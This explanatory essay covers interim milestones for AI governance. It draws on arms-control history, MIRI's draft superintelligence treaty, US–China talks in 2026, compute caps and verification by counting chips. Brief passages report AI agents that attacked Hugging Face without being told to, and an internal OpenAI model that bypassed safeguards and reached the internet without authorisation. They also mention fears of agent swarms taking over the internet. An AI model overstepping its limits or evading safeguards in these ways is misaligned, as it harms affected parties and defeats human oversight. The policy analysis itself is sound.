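# Interim Milestones on the Way to Long-Term AI Governance Goals

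## What an interim milestone is and why distant goals need them

An interim milestone is a commitment that others can check and that brings a policy closer to its end-state, the distant condition it aims for. Diplomats have long used such milestones in arms control and disarmament, where goals like a world without chemical weapons were too distant for any government to reach in one step. Researchers, legislators and AI companies now propose them for advanced AI, where one possible end-state is AI that humans can reliably control.

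Distant goals are hard to work towards directly. If a government promises to reach some condition by 2050, nobody can show in 2030 that it has broken the promise, and the ministers who made it will have left office long before the deadline. Each party also has a reason to let the others start first, because restraint means giving something up now for a reward that comes at the end. A milestone gives the parties a near-term target that they can fail to meet.

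AI poses a further difficulty because the goal may be decades away and the danger much nearer. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, think it could take decades of dedicated research to understand how to build superintelligence safely. By superintelligence they mean AI that substantially surpasses humans in every strategically relevant activity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about the next six to twelve months. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Both forecasts are judgements and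 could be badly off. But if they are even roughly right, a policy that sets out only the final goal offers no protection in the years before that goal is reached.

Most of the worry concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general AI capability at the time, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff used chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023, and then agents that could write entire files. In full recursive self-improvement, each system would build its successor with no human involved. A fault in one generation could then pass to later ones without anyone having looked for it.

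### From aspiration to milestone

"AI must remain under human control" is an aspiration that almost anyone can sign, because it doesn't commit anyone to a specific action. To turn it into a milestone, the drafters have to specify who must act, what they must do, how much of it counts as done, and how others will check.

Companies' safety pledges have often said who would act and what they would do, but little else. In a press release of 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said that Meta had promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their technology outpaced their ability to operate it safely. The office criticised both companies for not taking meaningful steps to back up their promises. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models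 after an internal model bypassed safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Without an agreed measure, outsiders cannot determine whether the pause fulfilled OpenAI's pledge.

Suppose instead that a government forbids companies to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP until an inspector has seen their records. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and an upper limit of this kind is a compute cap. Engineers estimate the total for a typical language model with a rule of thumb:

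training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text the company trains it on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the cap. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in about a week at full speed. The measure is attractive because chips, hours and electricity leave traces that an inspector can count. However, it is only a proxy for ability, because better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations.

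The history of arms control supports this insistence on clear terms. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, surveys past attempts at arms control and finds that agreements work best around a simple rule such as "no gas", while ambiguous ones risk a return to widespread use of the weapon. The report also covers verification, the procedures by which one party establishes whether another has kept a commitment. States may send inspectors or rely on their own intelligence services, so long as they can see enough to judge compliance. Governments resist this openness because it can expose their military weaknesses to a rival even as it reassures that rival.

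### Dates, gates and reciprocal steps

A dated milestone is one that a party must meet by a fixed calendar date. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, obliged the original parties that held chemical weapons to destroy them by 29 April 2007. Each party first made a baseline declaration of what it held, so inspectors could follow the work by measuring reductions against it.

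A gate is a milestone, with no set date, that a party must meet before an activity may continue. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose one in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill. The bill would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Drafters can also attach a gate to a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability at which the gate or some new duty applies. Business Standard reported that OpenAI's leaders have proposed safeguards of this sort before systems cross successive levels. A bare waiting period is weaker than a gate because it ends on schedule, whether or not anyone has shown that the system is safe.

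In a reciprocal step, one party acts after another or together with it. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts. Neither side waited for a treaty or accepted inspections of these cuts, so the exchange was quick but hard to check. Parties can also combine these forms. For example, two rivals might each file a declaration by the same date and let further work proceed only once both declarations had passed inspection.

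### What a milestone can do before the goal arrives

The most obvious use of a milestone is to limit danger now. A compute cap that holds for five years protects people to some degree during that time, even if the parties never reach their long-term goal. CNAS counts the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as at least temporary successes, and argues that even partly successful agreements can reduce harm.

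Milestones also help the parties learn about each other. The rivals whose restraint matters most trust each other least, so a small commitment lets each side see how the other behaves before making a larger one. The smallest commitments are confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or a data exchange, which lower mistrust without limiting capability. One example is the channel for AI incidents on which the United States and China agreed in September 2026. Amodei's proposal for companies goes further. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company, with employee-like access, to verify whether it follows its safety commitments, and he points to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

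Some milestones are worth having mainly for what they leave behind, such as trained inspectors, legal definitions and records in a common format. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI on demand. They favour an eventual halt, but they think people who doubt the need for one should want the switch too, since the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

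In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies made a similar case by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together, though it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need the option to buy time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for doing so together do not exist. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, as well as Amodei and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like the laboratories to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

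The request is incomplete as a milestone because it says who should act and what they should do, but not how to measure or verify the result. Its weight comes from its signatures, and it attracted a broad range of signers partly because of what it left out. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting in a personal capacity on *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Others could sign simply because they wanted slowing down to be an option.

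Finally, a milestone can show whether the goal is feasible. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities from the air. CNAS notes that they held back at first in wartime, but gave up once they found how hard it was to fight within the limits. Governments could test limits on AI with much less harm. If a handful of willing governments cannot keep track of the chips in their own data centres, a worldwide halt is unlikely to work, and it is better to learn that early. But failure is good evidence that a goal is infeasible only if the parties really tried, since a state may also miss a target because it has lost interest.

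### The rival end-states for AI

People who accept the need for steps still disagree about where the steps should lead.

**A halt until superintelligence can be built safely.** In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to forbid work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports the project. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon both signed it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Each of the two requirements is a relaxation condition, meaning a condition that loosens a limit once it is met. Barnett and Scher call for a wider halt on frontier AI, arguing that nobody yet knows how to control such systems. They concede that the halt would be difficult to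 implement and would delay AI's benefits.

**Continued development at a controlled pace** would have companies keep building, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up and for outsiders to confirm that it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Critics doubt that the measures he proposes for slowing development are strong enough. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, said they would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line".

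Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and have the United States seek agreements against it worldwide, because they consider it irresponsible to build machines that people cannot fully control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The ban's scope depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined, and Sanders and Casar include systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the vast superiority the word usually suggests.

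Some people want AI to develop faster, with few limits. President Donald Trump promised in September 2026 that he would never "stifle" AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He presents AI as a race with China that the United States must win, and *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports his view that winning would itself help to address the risks. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a moral argument in a manifesto that Fortune (2023) covered, claiming that any slowing of AI causes deaths that the technology could have prevented. Trump's government does restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, even as he opposes "any form of robust regulation", as Business Standard reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

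### Where the method comes from

Governments were proposing staged controls on weapons long before AI governance. American diplomats proposed staged international control of atomic energy in 1946, and in the early 1960s Washington and Moscow each put forward plans for general disarmament in stages. Neither effort produced a treaty of that scope. Narrower agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons did better, and CNAS thinks each working treaty probably improved the odds of another. AI proposals draw on this record. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, includes prison terms of up to twenty years, which its sponsors liken to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But AI is harder to control than missiles because it has far more civilian uses.

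## Working back from an end-state to a series of steps

Planners can look for milestones by working forward from what the parties would accept today to what they might accept next, or by working backward from the end-state. To work backward, they ask what must be true for the end-state to hold, then turn each unmet condition into a step that others can check. If a step is still too big, they break it down the same way until they reach one that a government could start this year.

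The fullest published example for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for the United States and China that other countries could join. Its end-state is a world in which nobody builds superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which requires a halt in every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are rough, and they measure the time to reach today's frontier, which may be well short of superintelligence.

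Applied to the draft treaty, with the steps simplified, the procedure gives something like this:

| What must be true | What is missing | A step others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Governments know where the large stocks of AI chips are | Many chips are untracked, including smuggled ones | Each government registers data centres above an agreed size and declares the total |
| Inspectors can tell what the chips are doing | The methods still need research and trials | Each side lets the other's inspectors try the methods at one data centre |
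| Better algorithms do not make limits on chips useless | No treaty restricts AI research | Each government bans listed kinds of research and lets outsiders interview researchers |
| Every country able to build superintelligence joins or can be stopped | No such coalition exists | The United States and China sign, then other countries with many advanced chips |
| Leaders want a halt | Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist | None is obvious |

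The treaty proposed in the first row depends on steps taken before it enters into force. Scher and colleagues measure clusters of chips in H100-equivalents, the H100 being a common Nvidia AI chip. On the treaty's first day, they want governments to have registered every cluster of more than 10,000. Clusters of about 1,000 would follow by day 10, those of about 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters, of just over 16, in the second year. Governments could move that fast only if they already knew where the clusters were, so the plan has them monitoring clusters above 1,000 before the treaty begins. To do that, they need owners to report what they hold, which a legislature could require through ordinary domestic law without waiting for a treaty.

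### MIRI's six stages

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues arrange their steps into six stages. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and stress that it is only one possible pathway. In a post about countries that might refuse to join, however, the MIRI Technical Governance Team referred to "our recommended rollout phases". Plausibility is enough for a scenario, but a recommendation ought to also explain why finishing one stage would lead governments to begin the next.

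Stage One would open with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese heads of state rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. The promise would build on the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls that agreement the most significant advance from talks with otherwise modest results. Both governments would also start tracking chips and AI research, make limited declarations of what they found, and fund early work on verification.

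Not much in Stage One can be checked. A government would notice an attack on its own power grid but would still have to work out who was behind it and whether AI had carried it out. Tracking chips is more useful for later stages, because once each side has counted its own, it can declare a baseline that inspectors can later test.

In Stage Two, senior AI and cybersecurity officials on both sides would get secure lines to each other. Once a year, each government would give the other a confidential account of its most consequential AI systems, covering their purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of its data centres. Each government would withhold the algorithms and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Each would also give notice before training or deploying a model above an agreed size. Other countries could begin voluntary disclosures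 in a standard format.

Some of this information would be easy to check. Satellites can spot data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents by their electrical substations and waste heat, so leaving one off the list would be risky. A government's account of a system's purpose is much harder to confirm from outside. Still, after a few rounds each side would have a rough estimate of the other's computing power and some idea of how honest its disclosures were. Negotiators need that estimate before they can discuss limits, because otherwise neither side knows what it is asking the other to give up.

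In Stage Three, the two governments would negotiate a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the movement of chips into monitored facilities, and restrictions on research. Meanwhile, they would test ways to verify how chips are used. These trials could fail without anyone having broken a promise, so this is a good time to find out that a method doesn't work. If the trials succeed, both sides would enter the treaty having already seen its inspections in practice.

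Stage Four puts the treaty into force. The appendix covers this stage in one line because the rest of the draft explains the treaty's contents. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the proposal, adds that more countries would join at this point while the international community tried to persuade the holdouts. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering members the use of shared computing clusters for beneficial purposes and denying non-members advanced chips and the machines that make them.

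In Stage Five, the halt would give researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and give governments time to prepare for economic disruption, misuse and dangerous concentrations of power. Scher and colleagues expect this list to change as people learn more. In Stage Six, the world would apply the solutions and build superintelligence safely. These last two stages are closer to aspirations than milestones, because there is no test for whether the problems have been solved and no one assigned to judge. This also leaves open how the halt would end.

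### The order in A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, puts the prohibition first. In Phase 0 (Safety), governments immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1 (Stability), they build an international system strong enough to keep those restrictions in place despite rivalry between states and rogue developers' attempts to evade them. Phase 2 (Flourishing) is for developing the science needed to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

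Each phase must achieve a result that the next can safely rely on. Phase 0 has to gain time, because diplomats can't build a lasting system while companies are months away from making it irrelevant. Phase 1 has to make the restrictions durable, because 20 years of research would be worth little if one country abandoned them in the fifth year. The two plans have much the same end-state, safe development after a secure halt, but they differ on what should happen while the parties still distrust each other.

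MIRI's sequence goes through three stages of declarations, disclosures and negotiations before it prohibits any training. That is easier to start, but companies could keep building larger models throughout, and the appendix sets no date for this to end. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes rapid feedback loops in AI research and the spread of hardware more likely, either of which could make verification much harder. Miotti and his co-authors would limit the danger sooner, but governments would have to take the most demanding step first, when they are least sure that their rivals will take it too. MIRI's order looks sensible if superintelligence is 15 years away, but if it is three years away, the first three stages could take up all of that time.

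### Stage One and the events of 2026

American and Chinese officials have already begun something that resembles the early stages. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were poorly matched, with the Americans sending technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable given the pace of the technology. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks.

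At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the dialogue has no mandate to prevent superintelligence in MIRI's sense. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean at the leaders' expected meeting in Shenzhen.

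This promise just about qualifies as a dated milestone, because it had a deadline and anyone could see whether the two sides met. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, so the two sides kept the promise if that summit was the intended exchange. But the promise set no minimum for what they had to exchange, so two governments could keep it every year without learning anything about each other's systems.

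The incident channel, also agreed in September, is more substantial but less complete. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

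Experts do not agree on where that threshold should lie. In the same VOA report, Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Officials might use the channel every month under Triolo's threshold but could go years without using it under Chan's. Until the governments agree on one, nobody can tell whether an unused channel means that no incident has qualified or that a government has failed to report one. The channel is a confidence-building measure in outline, and it will become a milestone once the governments set a threshold and a start date.

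In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he repeated that they had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Because the exchange is only an expectation, neither government would break a promise if it never happened. They could easily strengthen it by each agreeing to hand over the test procedure for one category of danger, such as help with biological weapons, by a certain date.

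According to Bessent, the Shenzhen summit also produced an understanding about military AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second version is much narrower, since an AI system that picks targets for a single drone would fall under the first but probably not the second.

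VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Xi did call for AI to remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but that is a general principle he had voiced before. The understanding therefore doesn't meet the definition of a milestone, because there is no agreed text to compare with anyone's conduct. Even an agreed text wouldn't be enough, because outsiders can see that a missile has been fired but not whether an officer weighed the decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

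Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work. The leaders expected to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their next chance to put something in writing.

The governments have taken the steps in a different order from MIRI's scenario. An incident channel belongs to Stage Two, although Scher and colleagues also list AI hotlines among the things governments could set up today. The joint declaration on cyberattacks, which opens Stage One, has not appeared. The reversal may be an improvement, because the declaration depends more on the channel than the other way around. No government ordered the July attack on Hugging Face. If a similar swarm attacked a Chinese power company, the declaration would help little unless American officials had a channel for quickly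 explaining that the attack was an accident.

The more worrying omission is chip tracking, on which the later stages depend. Nothing the two governments announced resembles it, and the chip dispute has made tracking harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. An honest Chinese declaration would reveal how many of those chips there are and perhaps where, and Washington could use that information to enforce its export controls. Beijing has good reason to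 refuse unless the United States first promises not to use the declarations that way.

### Where the political will would have to come from

The technical parts of MIRI's sequence build on each other well. Tracking makes declarations possible, declarations give inspectors claims to check, and tested inspections make a treaty enforceable. The political parts build on each other less well, and the largest gap is between Stages Two and Three.

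In Stage Two, governments give up some secrecy. In Stage Three, they begin negotiating a limit that would stop their companies from training new models as large as some they have already released. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit. Exchanging annual disclosures would give a president no reason to accept such a limit, and might make leaders less willing to do so. If the disclosures showed that the United States was far ahead, American leaders could conclude that they should keep going. Chinese leaders could conclude from a narrow gap that they might still catch up. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that China already believes this and that the belief complicates any talks on cooperation.

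The gap may come from how the sequence was built. Scher and colleagues say they considered how governments reached past transparency and confidence-building agreements. The first two stages therefore look planned forward from what rivals have accepted before, while the last three follow from the treaty and its purpose. The change comes at Stage Three, where the scenario works only if governments that wanted better information start wanting a halt.

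In its *Summary*, MIRI answers the general complaint that states lack the will. It says this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or better understanding among policymakers could prompt rapid action. This is a fair point about politics, but these causes all lie mostly outside the six stages, so the reply implies that finishing one stage may not be enough to bring about the next.

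The Hugging Face attack in 2026 was a small test of whether a near miss can change leaders' minds. Two months later, the US and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel, but they had already decided in May to start a dialogue, so the attack didn't cause the talks themselves. It didn't make leaders want limits either. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. McGuire thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. A much worse incident might still have a much larger effect.

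MIRI's early stages make more sense as preparation for a shift in political will that something else causes. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this when they write that states would probably adopt such a treaty only amid widespread concern about AI. If that concern arose suddenly after a disaster, governments that already had chip registers and tested inspection methods could act quickly, while those that had waited for leaders to be convinced might need years to catch up. On this view, the slow technical tasks should come first, even if they persuade no one.

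A planner could also treat political will as one more missing condition and work backward from it. The limited public disclosures about emerging risks in Stage One are a possible starting point, and the incident reports that Triolo wants companies to file could supply the material. The United States and China might commit to publishing a joint account of the year's serious incidents by a fixed date, with each government confirming those that occurred on its own territory. Anyone could check whether the account had appeared, and legislators in both countries would have the same facts. Those facts might not persuade them, but if several such reports left opinion unchanged, planners would know not to design later stages that depend on information alone to create political will.

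Political will could run short again after the treaty is in force. Stage Five may last for decades, and the treaty's members would have to keep giving up the profits and military advantages of better AI throughout. If the halt works, there may be no new disasters to remind them why they agreed to it. The appendix describes governments cooperating continuously during these years and adapting the treaty as circumstances change, but it doesn't explain what would keep a new generation of leaders interested.

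## Making a milestone checkable

Each government that accepts a limit will need to know whether the others are keeping it. Arms-control negotiators have usually made this possible in steps. They choose an object that both sides can count. Each side declares how many it has and then keeps the other up to date. Inspectors check the declarations, and an agreed body deals with any remaining doubts. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) set out all of these steps in great detail. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I*.

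### What START counted

A long-range nuclear arsenal is dangerous mostly because of its warheads, but warheads are small enough to hide. Negotiators therefore based START's limits on larger objects that satellites could see, such as missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers, and agreed on rules for calculating the number of warheads from them. The U.S. State Department's copy of the full treaty, *START Treaty*, contains these rules. Every deployed launcher counted as holding one missile, even if its crew had removed the missile. Every missile counted as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type. For example, the Soviet Union could keep 154 of its heaviest missiles, which counted as ten warheads each and used up 1,540 of its warhead allowance.

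New types of missile needed a further rule, because a government might build a large missile, test it with a single warhead and add more later. For most new types, START therefore set a minimum:

minimum warheads = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested on the missile

Throw-weight is roughly the load a missile can carry, and the parties rounded the result down. If a missile could lift 4,000 kg and its lightest tested warhead weighed 300 kg, the formula gave 5.3, so the missile counted as carrying at least five warheads.

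The negotiators agreed that a silo would count as existing once workers had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. Without this rule, a government could have kept nearly finished silos out of the count.

The reductions came in three phases, and each side had to be under the following ceilings by the end of each:

| What counted | After 3 years (December 1997) | After 5 years (December 1999) | After 7 years (December 2001) |
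|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| All warheads, under the counting rules | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |

Even three years is a long time to wait for evidence that a rival is serious. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), the Soviet Union also agreed in a side letter to eliminate 22 launchers for its heaviest missiles every year. This gave the Americans something to check after the first year.

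### Declarations, inspections and doubts

START's baseline declaration listed the numbers and locations of each side's missiles, launchers and bombers, with diagrams of the bases, storage sites and factories that served them. The two sides exchanged all the data again every six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, and notified each other of changes in between. The notices went through two permanently staffed centres, which had to acknowledge each one within an hour.

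Both sides checked these declarations from a distance, mainly with satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, though ordinary cover at missile bases was allowed. Seven times a year, either side could ask the other to bring mobile launchers and bombers at chosen bases into the open. During test flights, missiles had to broadcast their measurements without encryption, apart from a small yearly quota of exceptions, so each side could learn what the other's missiles could do.

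Inspectors then checked what satellites could not. The treaty provided for twelve types of inspection and exhibition, each with a narrow purpose. In a baseline inspection, inspectors went to a declared site and compared what they found with the opening declaration. In a reentry vehicle inspection, they checked that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty allowed for its type. (A reentry vehicle is the casing that brings a warhead back through the atmosphere.) In other inspections, they confirmed that the other side had destroyed a launcher or closed a base, or looked for secret assembly of mobile missiles at a suspect site. At exhibitions, each side showed the other its types of missile so that inspectors could measure them and tell them apart later.

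Mobile missiles were the hardest to count because they could move between satellite passes, so under START each side tracked the other's from the factory. American monitors could work permanently at the gates of the Soviet plants at Votkinsk and Pavlograd, and Soviet monitors could do the same at a plant in Promontory, Utah. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that these monitors could inspect every vehicle and container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. Each mobile missile also had its own identifying mark.

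The two countries took doubts to a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts, which met in private and decided by consensus. It couldn't compel either country to act, but Wasil and colleagues report that the two countries resolved their START disputes there or through other diplomatic channels. The commission's job was probably easier because the other steps overlapped heavily. To hide a mobile missile, a government would have had to assemble it away from the monitored plants, hide it from satellites, leave it out of every data exchange and hope that nobody inspected the site.

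### New START without its inspectors

New START replaced the treaty in February 2011 with lower limits and lighter verification. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The new treaty dropped the monitors at missile plants. Wasil and colleagues suggest this may be because the monitors were expensive and the two countries trusted each other more. Each side could still make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

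The checks then ended, but the limits stayed in place. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to restart them. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data, notifications and missile test measurements. In response, the United States withheld its own. Both governments said they would still keep to the limits.

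For the next three years, American officials had to judge Russia's compliance from satellites and other intelligence. They found no large-scale activity above the limits. But they concluded in their report for 2024 that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. A few extra warheads would hardly change the military balance, but the United States could no longer establish whether a breach had occurred, which was a more serious loss. Satellites can count silos, but they can't show how many warheads each missile carries, which reentry vehicle inspections had checked.

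New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Each side can still watch from a distance whether the other keeps to the limits, but neither has to allow closer inspection.

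The number of launchers is a weaker measure of the threat than it used to be, because the United States and Russia could both put more warheads on the missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both loaded everything they could, which the Federation thinks highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that the first summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced a pledge of further dialogue but no new limits.

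Since inspectors are unlikely to return soon, the Federation describes how countries could help each other's satellites count launchers and bombers. This might save part of the system, but the number of warheads on each missile would remain uncertain.

### Chips in place of launchers

An agreement on AI would need something to count in place of launchers, and in their draft treaty Scher and colleagues use AI chips. They argue that counting chips is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and because frontier developers need thousands of them. Only a few companies make the chips, so governments could track new ones from the factory, much as START's monitors tracked mobile missiles.

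The draft combines two limits. It forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. It also sorts training runs by the total computation they use:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, they need neither.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use half of that. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in a little over two days.

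That last figure makes START's counting rules hard to copy. START's negotiators could presume that every launcher was loaded because a launcher has little other purpose. If inspectors presumed that every chip was training a forbidden model, almost any large data centre would be in breach within days, even one that only answers customers' questions with existing models. Inspectors can count chips to see who could break the cap, but they must learn what the chips are doing to find out who has broken it.

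The tools for the two tasks are at very different stages:

| Step | Under START | For AI training | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a baseline | Numbers, sites and diagrams | A register of chips, owners and data centres | Needs new laws but little new technology |
| Exchange data | Notices and six-monthly updates | Reports of chips made, sold, moved or scrapped | Same as above, though smuggled chips leave gaps |
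| Watch from outside | Satellites | Satellites, power use and intelligence | Works for large sites, much less well for small ones |
| Inspect what is there | Measure missiles and count warheads | Count chips and check them for tampering | Inspectors could adapt nuclear methods |
| Inspect how it is used | Little needed | Tell training from ordinary use, and measure its scale | Physical access is possible now, but methods that protect secrets are still research |
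| Resolve doubts | Joint commission | A similar body led by the United States and China | Needs only political agreement |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI chips would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. The most important preparation is developing a way to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's software and data, at a price owners will accept.

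Baker points to one possible method from work by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would test whether that record could account for the fingerprints. If the developer had secretly trained a different model, no honest record would account for them.

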